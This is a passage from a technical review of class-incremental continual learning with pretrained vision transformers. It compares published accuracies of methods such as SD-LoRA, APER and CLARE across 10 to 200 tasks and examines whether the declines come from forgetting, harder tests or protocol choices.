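With 768 features and a rank of 10, each product has 15,360 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. The method adds all the updates into one network, so it does not have to choose among them at test time, but each new update also changes the features of every old class. InfLoRA restricts each new update to directions intended not to interfere with earlier tasks. SD-LoRA separates each update into a direction and a magnitude, freezes the old directions and keeps training the magnitudes.

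APER, from *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2023), trains an adapter on the first task's classes, freezes it, and combines the adapted features with the original ones. After that, it only stores an average feature vector for each new class. The features can't drift once the adapter is frozen, but later classes rely on adaptation to the first task alone. On ImageNet-R, the first task has 20 classes in a 10-task run and only four in a 50-task run.

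### From 10 tasks to 50 on ImageNet-R

*CODA-Prompt* and *InfLoRA* (2024) tested ImageNet-R at 5, 10 and 20 tasks and no further. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, compared the four families at 10, 20 and 50 equal tasks, all on a ViT-B/16 and all without exemplars. The final accuracies on ImageNet-R are:

| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | Fall from 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
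| L2P | 69.77 | 55.78 | 63.45 | 6.32 |
| DualPrompt | 67.18 | 61.77 | 56.33 | 10.85 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.27 | 64.68 | 57.57 | 14.70 |
| EASE | 76.17 | 74.62 | 70.63 | 5.54 |
| SEMA | 77.84 | 69.60 | 59.32 | 18.52 |
| InfLoRA | 75.65 | 71.01 | 62.62 | 13.03 |
| SD-LoRA | 77.34 | 75.26 | 63.28 | 14.06 |
| APER | 67.95 | 64.33 | 64.83 | 3.12 |
| CLARE | 79.73 | 77.73 | 76.52 | 3.21 |

The ranking at 10 tasks poorly predicts the ranking at 50. SEMA is the best of the earlier methods at 10 tasks but third from last at 50. APER is second from last at 10 tasks but behind only EASE and CLARE at 50. SD-LoRA loses two points between 10 and 20 tasks and 12 between 20 and 50, so a test that stops at 20 tasks would miss most of its decline. The pattern is similar on ImageNet-A, where SD-LoRA falls from 55.96 to 41.28 between 10 and 50 tasks, APER from 49.57 to 48.58, and CLARE from 61.36 to 57.98.

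L2P's accuracy drops 14 points between 10 and 20 tasks and then recovers almost eight at 50. Nothing about how L2P works suggests this pattern, and Fu and colleagues don't explain it. An earlier paper by Lou and colleagues, all three of whom also co-wrote *CLARE*, may partly explain it. That paper gives the same L2P scores as *CLARE* at 10 and 20 tasks but 48.33 at 50, which makes the decline steady and much steeper. It also gives APER 61.12 at 50 tasks, which removes APER's small recovery.

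### How CLARE rations its parameters

CLARE uses a single adapter for all tasks and never lets a task change a parameter that an earlier task has used. For each new task it does the following:

1. It trains all the free adapter parameters for five epochs. The loss includes a penalty proportional to the total distance the parameters move from their starting values, so most of them barely move.
2. It ranks the free parameters by how far they moved anyway and selects the top 5%.
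3. It resets the adapter to its state before step 1 and trains only the selected parameters, for 20 epochs and without the penalty.
4. It freezes those parameters permanently.

The 5% applies to what is still free, so the share shrinks with every task. After T tasks the used fraction of the adapter is

1 − 0.95^T

which is 92% after 50 tasks and 99.4% after 100. The first task gets 5% of the adapter, the fiftieth gets 0.4% and the hundredth gets 0.03%.

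To test the shrinking share, Fu and colleagues gave every task a constant share of the parameters instead. They tried 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1% and kept the best result. The constant share made almost no difference at 10 tasks on ImageNet-R (79.60 against 79.73), but at 100 tasks on a larger dataset it lowered final accuracy from 66.88 to 53.17. They attribute the drop to tasks overwriting one another, since 100 tasks with 5% each would use every parameter five times on average.

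The best share of the free parameters to take per task depends on the number of tasks. Taking 10% raises accuracy slightly at 10 tasks but lowers it by 7.6 points at 100. Taking 1% lowers accuracy by 6.6 points at 10 tasks and by 1.3 at 100. Between 2.5% and 5%, the differences are under half a point at both lengths, which is useful when the number of tasks isn't known in advance.

The way CLARE picks its parameters matters mainly in long runs. Choosing the same number of free parameters at random lowers accuracy by half a point at 10 tasks and by 5.7 points at 100. When Fu and colleagues removed the restriction altogether, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell to 0.23%. Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%, and Wan and colleagues got 65% from unprotected LoRA on the same ten-task split. The 0.23% result looks more like a training failure than ordinary forgetting, so its gap from CLARE's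 accuracy is a poor measure of the benefit of CLARE's rule.

Final accuracy at 50 tasks stays between 76.38 and 76.65 whether the adapter's bottleneck has 16, 32, 64 or 128 channels. Fu and colleagues conclude that CLARE has enough parameters. Another explanation is that the later tasks don't train the adapter much. Half of its free parameters are used up after 14 tasks, and each later task changes it so little that CLARE may behave like APER with a longer period of adaptation. Accuracy on each new task as it arrives would help to distinguish these explanations, but Fu and colleagues report only final and average accuracy. They accept that the free parameters will run out on much longer streams, and suggest adding a new adapter at that point.

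### A hundred tasks and more

ImageNet-R has too few classes for 100 sizeable tasks, so Lou and colleagues assembled OmniBenchmark-1K, which has 1,000 classes, about 169,000 training images and about 20 test images per class. Fu and colleagues use it for their 100-task test, with ten classes per task. Their scores can't be compared with the ImageNet-R scores to measure a decline, because the final test has five times as many classes. The 200-task runs by Lou and colleagues can be compared more fairly with the 100-task scores, since they divide the same 1,000 classes into groups of five.

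| Method | Final accuracy, 100 tasks | Final accuracy, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 48.87 | 45.25 |
| DualPrompt | 49.45 | 45.62 |
| CODA-Prompt | 51.75 | 47.56 |
| EASE | 53.54 | 55.13 |
| SEMA | 33.96 | 19.95 |
| APER | 62.24 | 61.53 |
| InfLoRA | 27.01 | not reported |
| SD-LoRA | 28.15 | not reported |
| CLARE | 66.88 | not reported |
| CaRE | 68.27 | 67.46 |

APER beats the other earlier methods in the table by more than eight points, although it stops adapting its features after ten classes. Doubling the number of tasks lowers its accuracy by less than a point.

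Lou and colleagues also tested two sequences that start with the same 100 classes and add the other 900 in either 150 steps of six or 300 steps of three. APER's final accuracy is 62.99 in both cases, as expected, because its features and class averages don't depend on how the later classes are grouped. L2P scores 10.49 and 9.03, far below its result with tasks of equal size.

CaRE, the method Lou and colleagues propose, adds an adapter, a small classifier and a router to each transformer block for every task. The classifiers that are most certain about an image select two routers, and each router selects three adapters. CaRE scores slightly higher than CLARE both here and at 50 tasks on ImageNet-R (76.98 against 76.52), but Fu and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. They also leave out MOS, an adapter method that reaches 64.27 at 100 tasks, the best result apart from those of CaRE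 and CLARE. CLARE leads MOS by 2.6 points, compared with 4.6 points over APER. CLARE has the advantage of ending with one adapter, whereas CaRE adds 91 million parameters over the 100 tasks.

The collapse of SD-LoRA to 28.15 comes from a single class order. Fu and colleagues repeated three of their comparisons over three seeds:

| Final accuracy, mean ± standard deviation | CLARE | SD-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
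| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 79.48 ± 0.45 | 77.50 ± 0.38 |
| ImageNet-A, 50 tasks | 57.49 ± 0.62 | 41.33 ± 1.91 |
| OmniBenchmark-1K, 100 tasks | 67.10 ± 0.46 | 13.27 ± 12.83 |

SD-LoRA clearly does badly at 100 tasks, but its scores vary too much to quote a single figure. Their spread is almost as large as their mean, and if the run that scored 28.15% is one of the three, the other two averaged under 6%. Long runs aren't always this unstable. When Lou and colleagues tried three other class orders at 100 tasks, the standard deviations for L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt, EASE and APER were all below 0.7.

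### What other groups get at 50 tasks

Several groups have run the same methods on ImageNet-R split into 50 tasks. Their final accuracies are:

| Source | L2P | DualPrompt | CODA-Prompt | APER | InfLoRA | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 63.45 | 56.33 | 57.57 | 64.83 | 62.62 | 70.63 |
| Lou and colleagues | 48.33 | 47.40 | 45.43 | 61.12 | not run | 68.67 |
| *LoRA Subtraction for Drift-Resistant Space in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* | 55.89 | 61.50 | 48.89 | not run | 60.49 | 68.54 |
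| Wan and colleagues | not run | not run | 48.89 | not run | 61.91 | 68.53 |

The results for InfLoRA and EASE agree to within about two points across sources, so their declines look reliable. Results for the prompt methods differ by 12 to 15 points between sources, which is as much as some of these methods lose between 10 and 50 tasks. Wan and colleagues' result for CODA-Prompt has the same accuracy and standard deviation as the one in the row above, so it is probably a copy, not a separate run.

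CIFAR-100 is harder for InfLoRA. In *LoRA Subtraction for Drift-Resistant Space in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, its final accuracy over five seeds falls from 86.44 at 10 tasks to 56.65 at 50, and Wan and colleagues find nearly the same drop (86.20 to 55.19). DER, trained from scratch with 2,000 exemplars, ended at 59.08 on 50 tasks, so the 20-point advantage from pretraining at 10 tasks had disappeared by 50. EASE holds up better, falling from about 88 at 10 tasks to 82.10 in one group's results and 77.43 in the other's.

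*Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SD-LoRA over five seeds. On ImageNet-R, SD-LoRA's accuracy falls from 71.20 at 20 tasks to 63.27 at 40. On 300 classes of SUN, a dataset of scenes, its final accuracy falls from 54.06 at 30 tasks to 39.21 at 50, while the accuracy of APER (72.51 and 72.46) and of methods that fit a classifier to frozen features with a closed-form solution barely changes. These results support the steep decline that Fu and colleagues report. In the SUN runs, however, SD-LoRA's average incremental accuracy is lower than its final accuracy (25.52 against 39.21 at 50 tasks), although the average is normally higher.

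Published scores for the same method differ even at 10 tasks. On ImageNet-R, Le and colleagues report 59.26 for SD-LoRA, 18 points below its score in *CLARE*. That gap is larger than the drop *CLARE* reports between 10 and 50 tasks. Different starting networks may explain it. Le and colleagues name the exact ImageNet-21K checkpoint they load, while Fu and colleagues say only that theirs is a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Le and colleagues also trained a single LoRA module on all the classes at once and reached 75.27, which is lower than SD-LoRA's ten-task score in *CLARE*. A joint-training score from one paper therefore can't be used as an upper bound on scores from another.

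### Classes the network has already seen

The 200 classes of ImageNet-R come from ImageNet, whose classes are part of ImageNet-21K. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has therefore already learned from labelled photographs of the classes that count as new in the benchmark. Many CIFAR-100 classes, such as beaver and otter, also have counterparts in ImageNet-21K.

Shared images are a separate, smaller problem. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) counts the images that several common datasets share with ImageNet-21K. It finds none in the CIFAR-10 and CUB-200 test sets, and the worst case is a pets dataset, where 25 of the 3,669 test images are shared. Duplicates can matter where they are common. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), a model tested zero-shot on ImageNet scored 14 points higher on images that had leaked into its pretraining data than on images that hadn't. But a dataset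 that shares no images with ImageNet-21K can still share classes with it, such as bird species.

*CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) reports that CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, beat the best continual learning methods of the time on several benchmarks without further training. The paper acknowledges that CLIP's pretraining data may have included some of the test classes. A model that isn't trained further can't forget what it learned, so a high, flat accuracy curve on such a benchmark may owe little to continual learning.

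Lou and colleagues rejected ImageNet as a benchmark because it overlaps with the pretraining data. They built OmniBenchmark-1K from a collection whose makers had removed duplicates of ImageNet-21K, though some classes may still overlap if the makers removed only images. APER still does well on it, which suggests that its steady accuracy doesn't depend on duplicate images. Overlap also can't explain why SD-LoRA loses 14 points on ImageNet-R while CLARE loses three, because both start with the same knowledge from pretraining. It could still make accuracy fall less for all methods than it would on unfamiliar classes, and it probably gives the most help to methods that change the pretrained features least. None of these papers compares 10 tasks with 50 on classes known to be absent from pretraining, so the size of that effect is unknown.

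## Three explanations of the decline

Most methods score lower on the same final test after 50 tasks than after 5. Researchers give three explanations, and few hold only one of them. The first is that each extra round of training damages the network a little more. The second is that splitting the classes into more tasks makes the learning problem harder, so accuracy would fall even if the network forgot nothing. The third is that much of the decline comes from the rules of the experiment, several of which change with the number of tasks.

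### Damage that builds up in the learner

Douillard and colleagues write, when discussing PODNet's results, "Larger numbers of steps imply stronger forgetting." They use this as a premise without arguing for it separately. Arguments for the claim rest on several mechanisms, the simplest of which is overwriting.

Masana and colleagues distinguish two forms of overwriting. Weight drift is a change in the weights that old tasks relied on, and activation drift is the resulting change in the features of old images. Weights can change without changing the features much, so a method that protects only the features leaves the network more room to learn than one that protects the weights.

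Splitting the classes into more tasks exposes the average class to more of these updates. With T equal tasks, the average class goes through (T − 1)/2 rounds of training after its own, which is 2 rounds for 5 tasks and 24.5 for 50. If each round destroyed 2% of the network's remaining ability on the first classes, the network would keep 92% of its original ability on them after the 4 later rounds of a 5-task split, and 37% after the 49 later rounds of a 50-task split.

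The weak point of this arithmetic is that it uses the same 2% for both runs. On CIFAR-100, a task of two classes brings 1,000 new images and a task of 20 classes brings 10,000, so a small task may well do less harm. Douillard and colleagues expect the model to drift slowly during each small task. If the harm were proportional to the number of new images, both runs would be equally damaged, because both train on the same 50,000 images. The damage account therefore explains the decline only if the harm per round shrinks more slowly than the task does.

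Distillation is one reason to expect that, because the network copies its predecessor once per task, however small the task is. *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced WA, explains how the copying goes wrong. The distillation penalty compares the live network with its frozen copy only on the old classes. If the live network starts to mistake one old class for another, their outputs differ and the penalty rises. If it mistakes an old class for a new one, the old classes' scores can keep the same proportions, and the penalty stays low. Distillation therefore reduces confusion among old classes but does nothing to stop the drift towards new ones. The biased network then serves as the copy for the next task, and "the deviation will accumulate". *ScaIL* (2020) similarly hypothesises that distillation reinforces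 errors caused by the shortage of old images in the previous task.

Limited capacity is another reason accuracy falls. In the CLARE paper, Fu and colleagues describe a tradeoff in methods that keep one set of trainable parameters for all tasks. Learning each new task well overwrites parameters that earlier tasks need, but protecting those parameters leaves less and less room for new tasks, so the network learns them less well. The tradeoff gets worse in longer runs because more tasks compete for the same parameters.

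Fu and colleagues use "loss of plasticity" to mean a falling ability to learn new tasks, caused in their case by protecting old knowledge. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, use the term for a decline that happens without any such protection. After long training on changing data, many of a network's units are almost never active and the others become redundant, so the network learns less from each new task. To separate this from forgetting, they let the network keep training on all the old images while new classes arrived. It still ended up less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Randomly reinitializing a few little-used units prevented the loss, which suggests that it comes from ordinary training and isn't a fixed limit of the network.

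All of these mechanisms depend on the network continuing to change. They predict that splitting a dataset into 50 tasks instead of 5 will lower the final score, with the largest losses on the classes the network learned first. If loss of plasticity is the problem, accuracy on the newest classes should fall too, because the network would learn them less well than it learned the early ones. The clearest prediction is that a method that freezes its features, as APER does after the first task, should be equally accurate with 5 tasks and with 50, apart from any effect of the smaller first task.

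### A harder problem to learn

A finer split leaves the final test unchanged but makes it harder for the network to learn what the test requires. A network learns to separate two classes most easily when it trains on both at once, and in a run of 50 tasks few pairs of classes share a task. When classes fall in different tasks, the network never trains on them together and so has no training signal for telling them apart. Masana and colleagues call the result inter-task confusion and argue that it affects every layer, not only the classifier.

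*On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (Soutif-Cormerais et al., 2021) illustrates this with colours and shapes. Suppose the first task contains red squares and blue squares, and the second contains red circles and blue circles. Colour is enough to solve either task, so a network could learn both perfectly, forget nothing, and still be unable to tell a red square from a red circle. Replaying old images helps because the network then sees squares and circles together, but it sees only a few of the squares.

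Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, give the idea a formal basis. If every image belongs to exactly one class and one task, then for an image x

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x)

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is all that task-incremental learning requires. The second is task prediction, the probability that the image comes from task k. Kim, Xiao and colleagues measure both with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. They prove that if the within-task loss is at most ε and the task-prediction loss is at most δ, the class-incremental loss is at most ε + δ. They also prove that a model with a low class-incremental loss must have a low loss on both parts. The result holds for any trained model, whether or not it predicts a task explicitly.

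Splitting the dataset into more tasks shifts the difficulty from choosing a class within a task to choosing the task. With 5 tasks, the network has to choose one task out of 5 and then one class out of 20. With 50 tasks, it has to choose one task out of 50 and then one class out of 2. Both runs have 100 possible classes, but a network without stored images trains directly only on the choice within a task, which is the easy part of the 50-task run.

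Kim, Xiao and colleagues also connect task prediction to out-of-distribution detection, the ability to recognise that an image belongs to none of the classes a model was trained on. Suppose each task has its own detector, which gives 0.99 to images from that task and 0.01 to all others. One way to predict the task, used in one of their proofs, is to divide each detector's score by the sum of all the scores. With 5 tasks, the correct task gets 0.99 / (0.99 + 4 × 0.01), or 96%. With 50 tasks, it gets 0.99 / (0.99 + 49 × 0.01), or 67%. The detectors are equally good in both cases and there is no forgetting, but the sum includes 49 small errors instead of 4. Real detectors may not behave like this, and a detector trained on two classes may be worse than one trained on 20.

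The amount of data per task also matters. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that tasks learned together improve one another's features, and that a model trained on a sequence of small tasks loses this benefit. They give this loss more weight than the missing comparisons between tasks, so in their account too, the colour-and-shape problem explains only part of the gap.

This account predicts that accuracy falls from 5 tasks to 50 even if the network can still tell apart the classes within each old task. If the experimenter reveals each image's task at test time, accuracy should hold steady or even rise, since picking one of two classes in the 50-task split is easier than picking one of 20 in the 5-task split. Freezing the features should help only if they already separate classes the network hasn't been trained on, as pretrained features often do. Features learned from only the first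 two classes would not, even if they were perfectly preserved.

Like Masana and colleagues, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues object to the usual forgetting measure. They conclude that much of what papers report as forgetting comes from the growing number of classes the model must choose from.

### Choices in the protocol

Changing the number of tasks usually changes other things too. In an equal split of CIFAR-100, going from 5 tasks to 50 also cuts the first task from 20 classes to 2, so the learner starts with a poorer backbone. The averaging formula and the memory rule also affect short and long runs differently. A slope in a published table combines all these effects with whatever happens inside the learner.

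The training schedule may contribute to the decline. PODNet trains for 160 epochs on each CIFAR-100 task. Under the half-first protocol, the network sees a stored image from the first task another 800 times in a run with 5 steps and 8,000 times in a run with 50, while it still sees each new image 160 times. The longer run gives it ten times as many chances to memorise the same few old images, which may make them less useful for retaining their classes. Shortening the schedule for small tasks would give a different slope for the same method.

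Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object to how researchers choose hyperparameters. Researchers usually train through the whole sequence of tasks with many combinations of settings, then report the score of the best one on that same sequence. Many papers even tune on the test images, and Cha and Cho's examples include the papers on BiC, WA, PODNet, DER and FOSTER. They argue that tuning this way overstates what the methods can do, because nobody can rerun a real stream with better settings. They propose tuning on one dataset and testing on another, with the same number of tasks in both.

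Tuning can make the accuracy curve steeper or flatter. If researchers tune at 10 tasks and reuse the settings at 50, part of the fall comes from settings that no longer fit. If they retune for each length, the curve may look flatter than a user could achieve. CLARE's best setting differed between 10 tasks and 100. Cha and Cho ran sequences of only 6 and 10 tasks, so they didn't measure how tuning affects the slope.

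Class order is another choice. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lie of the Average* that most papers report the mean of three to five random orders, although N classes in K equal tasks of M classes can arrive in N!/(M!)^K different ways. For CIFAR-100, that is about 10^66 ways with 5 tasks and 10^143 with 50. The number of possible orders hardly affects the precision of a random sample, which depends on how widely the scores vary. But scores do vary widely between orders, so three runs can give a misleading mean and will almost certainly miss the worst cases.

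Lai and colleagues link this variation to the similarity of neighbouring tasks. When consecutive tasks have little in common, the network's parameters have to change more and it forgets more. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) argues that a longer sequence of tasks is more likely to include a bad arrangement. That is plausible for the worst case but less clear for the average, because good and bad transitions also have more chance to cancel out in a longer sequence.

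Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) question the benchmark itself in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*. In a split benchmark, each class appears in one task and never returns. They argue that short sequences of this kind led the field to conclude that new learning erases old knowledge. In their alternative, every task draws a few classes at random, so classes come back. Plain training then gains accuracy over hundreds of tasks, even though the network forgets between a class's appearances. With two of CIFAR-100's classes per task, a class would return every 50 tasks on average, so a standard 50-task run ends at about the time the average class would first return. Because classes repeat in their setting, it can't explain why one method's accuracy falls further than another's when classes don't repeat. It does bear on whether a steep fall on a split benchmark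 is good evidence of how a system would perform if it met the same things repeatedly.

If the protocol accounts for much of the slope, changing the first task, the memory, the schedule, the tuning or the class order should change the slope even when the learner stays the same. The ranking of methods should also change, as it did for PODNet and WA between the equal-split and half-first protocols.

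### Where the explanations overlap and where they part

Masana and colleagues list weight drift, activation drift, inter-task confusion and task-recency bias as causes of forgetting, and all four can operate in one run. Dohare and colleagues also combine two of the accounts. They accept that accuracy would fall as classes are added even if the network kept its full ability to learn, so they compare it with a network retrained on the same classes. Protocol choices often work through the other two mechanisms. For example, a larger memory both limits drift and lets the network compare old classes with new ones.

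Because the explanations overlap, some evidence fits more than one of them. Belouadah and colleagues found that confusion among old classes makes up a growing share of errors as a run goes on. Accumulating damage would produce that pattern, and so would a growing number of old classes that the network was never trained to tell apart.

In other places the accounts conflict. Lai and colleagues count an order as hard when it puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, because neighbouring tasks then have less in common. If missing comparisons were the main problem, that order should be the easy one, since the network would train on apples and pears side by side. The accounts differ on five broader questions:

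1. How much of the decline is a harder problem, and how much is forgetting? If the network is losing old knowledge, its accuracy on the early classes should fall even when the experimenter limits the possible answers to those classes. If the growing list of answers is to blame, that accuracy should hold steady.

2. Does the decline survive when the features stop changing? Overwriting and copied errors in the backbone end when its training ends. Confusion between classes that never trained together can continue.

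3. Has the network erased its old knowledge, does the classifier misread it, or did the network never learn it well? A new classifier on the same features should recover knowledge that the old one misreads. It can't recover what overwriting destroyed, or what a small task never taught.

4. How much do memory, training schedule, tuning and class order change the slope for the same learner? A large effect would mean that many published slopes describe the experiment as much as the method.

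5. What law does forgetting follow as tasks are added? A constant loss per task would let researchers extrapolate from 50 tasks to 500. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) instead models long-term forgetting as a curve that levels off, at a height that depends on how similar the tasks are. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports that each new task interferes less with the old ones as the network learns more of them, provided that it keeps practising the old ones. If either pattern holds in class-incremental learning, the fall between 5 tasks and 50 would overstate the fall still to come.

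## How much of the decline is a harder test rather than forgetting

Even for a learner that forgets nothing, average incremental accuracy doesn't stay level as the number of tasks grows, and the forgetting measure doesn't stay at zero, so neither score alone can show that a finer split causes more forgetting. Papers often attribute the lower accuracy of a finer split to forgetting anyway. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) reports that its method scores 53.70% on CIFAR-100 with 10 tasks and 44.03% with 20, and attributes the drop to the extra rounds of training, which give "more opportunities for Catastrophic Forgetting".

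### A perfect learner scores higher with more tasks

Take a learner that always matches joint training, and suppose that joint accuracy is 100 minus 0.25 for each class in the test. With all 100 classes it scores 75, however many tasks it took to get there. Its average incremental accuracy, however, depends on the sizes of the tests along the way. With T equal tasks, the tests cover 100/T classes, then 200/T, and so on up to 100, so the average test has 50 + 50/T classes and the score is

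87.5 − 12.5/T

| Number of tasks | Classes in the average test | Average incremental accuracy | Final accuracy | Joint-training bound in *DER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 85.0 | 75 | 80.40 |
| 10 | 55 | 86.25 | 75 | 80.41 |
| 20 | 52.5 | 86.9 | 75 | 81.49 |
| 50 | 51 | 87.25 | 75 | 81.74 |

The last column, from *DER*, is a real average for jointly trained networks. It rises by 1.3 points, a little over half the rise in the invented score.

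*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) reports both final and average incremental accuracy for a joint model on CIFAR-100. Final accuracy is 82.76 at both 10 and 20 tasks, while average incremental accuracy rises from 87.20 to 87.53. If joint accuracy fell by 0.1 points per class, the averages would be 87.26 and 87.51, within 0.06 points of the published ones. The TinyImageNet results in the same table don't fit this pattern. The joint average on that 200-class dataset is 77.03 at both 5 and 10 tasks, but the same kind of calculation gives a rise of about half a point.

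Raw averages therefore understate how much accuracy methods lose when the classes are split into more tasks. In the DER comparison, WA's average falls by 8.5 points between 5 tasks and 50, but its gap to the joint-training bound widens by 9.8. The correction matters most for methods with flat curves. Pruned DER loses 3.5 points on the raw score and 4.8 against the bound, over a third more.

Leaving out the first task, as Castro and colleagues do, doubles the distortion. The perfect learner would then score 82.5 at 5 tasks and 87.0 at 50, a rise of 4.5 points instead of 2.25.

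### The forgetting measure counts extra classes as forgetting

The forgetting measure, by contrast, overstates forgetting, because a task's best earlier accuracy comes from a test with fewer possible answers. The first task's best score normally comes from a two-class test in a 50-task run, where random guessing gets 50%, and from a twenty-class test in a 5-task run, where guessing gets 5%. Both runs end with a test on the same 100 classes.

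A later task's first test is harder because the network must choose among all the classes seen so far. When task 25 of 50 is first scored, for example, there are 50 possible answers. Averaged over every task but the last, the first test has 50 possible answers regardless of the number of tasks. The perfect learner above, if it does equally well on all classes, therefore gets a forgetting measure of 12.5 points with either 5 or 50 tasks, although it has forgotten nothing.

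The two figures agree because the calculation assumes a straight line. Real accuracy probably falls fastest while there are few classes, and if so, the false forgetting grows with T. The extreme case is a classifier that guesses blindly. It has nothing to forget, yet its expected forgetting measure is 1.6 points at 5 tasks and 3.6 at 50.

Masana and colleagues rejected the forgetting measure as a main score and have the same doubt about intransigence, which measures how poorly a network learns a new task by comparing it with a jointly trained reference. Both measures remain in use. For example, *Incremental learning for audio classification with Hebbian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines them for a run of five tasks. The forgetting measure can still rank methods roughly within one experiment, where T is fixed, but a rise in it between two values of T is much weaker evidence that a network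 forgets more.

### Cumulative accuracy and cumulative forgetting

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tried to repair the measure by keeping the list of possible answers fixed. Their cumulative accuracy is

b(t,k) = accuracy after task t on the test images of tasks 1 to k, when the network may answer only with classes from tasks 1 to k

When k equals t, b(t,k) is the usual accuracy on all classes so far. As t grows with k fixed, the test images and possible answers stay the same, so any fall in b(t,k) is a real loss. Cumulative forgetting after task t is the mean, over k = 1 to t − 1, of the highest value b(·,k) has reached minus b(t,k).

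They trained a ResNet-32 from scratch on CIFAR-100, replayed stored images, and after each task retrained the classifier on a balanced set of exemplars to remove its bias towards recent classes. Both measures are in points:

| Exemplars per class | Classic, 10 tasks | Cumulative, 10 tasks | Classic, 20 tasks | Cumulative, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
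| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

With 20 exemplars per class, final accuracy falls from 40.55% at 10 tasks to 34.2% at 20. The classic measure of forgetting rises by 11 points, but cumulative forgetting rises by only 0.2. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of the low accuracy.

The conclusion is sound for that row, but cumulative forgetting can miss some losses. It compares b(t,k) with its own best value, which damage done before task k arrives has already lowered. For example, a learner could get 90% on each new task and lose everything about it by the end of the next one. After task k it would classify 90/k percent of the images so far correctly, because it would get only the newest task's images right. By the end of the run it would be guessing among the old classes. Its cumulative forgetting would be about 25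 points in a 10-task run and under 4 in a 50-task run, though it would have lost all but the last task in both. So a low value doesn't prove that little was lost, and values from different T aren't comparable when forgetting is severe. The five-exemplar row may be a mild case, since its cumulative forgetting falls from 1.6 to 1.1 while final accuracy drops from 19.1% to 12.5%.

The result in the bottom row holds despite this objection. No term in the mean can be negative, so a mean of 0.4 points over nine values of k limits the loss on any one set of classes, including those of the first task, to 3.6 points. Nearly all the shortfall in the 10-task run with 20 exemplars was already present when the network was first tested on each set. For 20 tasks, the same reasoning gives a looser limit of 11.4 points for any one set.

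### How many pairs of classes ever meet

Finer splits leave fewer pairs of classes that ever share a task. Any class shares its task with 100/T − 1 of the other 99, so the share of pairs that meet is

(100/T − 1) / 99

| Number of tasks | Share of pairs in the same task | Look-alike pairs in the same task, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 38 |
| 10 | 9% | 18 |
| 20 | 4% | 8 |
| 50 | 1% | 2 |

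The last column shows how many of the 200 pairs within CIFAR-100's 20 families of five similar classes fall in the same task, on average, under a random class order. Direct comparison matters most for these pairs, but in a 50-task run the network can compare nearly all of them only through exemplars.

The formula implies that going from 5 tasks to 20 removes 83% of the pairs that going from 5 to 50 removes. If accuracy fell in proportion to the pairs removed, about 83% of the total fall would occur by 20 tasks. In the published averages, 82% of PODNet's fall occurs by then, but only 60% to 66% of the fall for iCaRL, BiC and WA. Something other than missing pairs must add to these three methods' losses between 20 and 50 tasks, unless losing the last few pairs lowers accuracy much more than losing the earlier ones.

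Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured the cost of missing comparisons more directly. They trained two versions of their network on the same images. One computes its error over all the classes so far, so its backbone can learn features that separate classes from different tasks. The other computes the error only within each task, as in task-incremental learning. Both then get the same retrained classifier. They also ran each version with every old image kept, which removes the usual cause of forgetting. The final accuracies are:

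| Error computed over | Old images kept | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes so far | 20 per class | 40.55 | 34.2 |
| Each task separately | 20 per class | 34.8 | 26.8 |
| All classes so far | all | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Each task separately | all | 56.6 | 51.8 |

The bottom row comes closest in these experiments to showing a harder problem without forgetting. The network is trained with access to every image, but its features are learned without comparing classes across tasks, and it loses 4.8 points when the tasks halve in size. With the usual 20 exemplars, the same version loses 8.0. These figures don't show that 4.8 of the 8.0 points come from the harder problem and the rest from forgetting, because the two runs start more than 20 points apart. But the accuracy lost to missing comparisons is clearly not small, and it grows with T.

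In the third row, where the network keeps all its data and compares all classes, accuracy does not fall when the number of tasks goes from 10 to 20. The extra rounds of training are therefore harmless by themselves, at least over this range. Accuracy falls when the network lacks old images, which both prevent forgetting and let it compare classes.

### Choosing the task and choosing the class

Kim and colleagues express class-incremental probability as the product of within-task prediction and task prediction, and the decline in accuracy can be divided in a similar way. If the right class has the highest score among all 100 classes, it also has the highest score within its own task, so every image classified correctly without the task label is also classified correctly with it. Class-incremental accuracy divided by task-incremental accuracy is therefore the share of images classified correctly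 with the task label that are still classified correctly without it. This ratio is a reasonable estimate of task prediction, but not an exact one, because a network can pick the right task and the wrong class.

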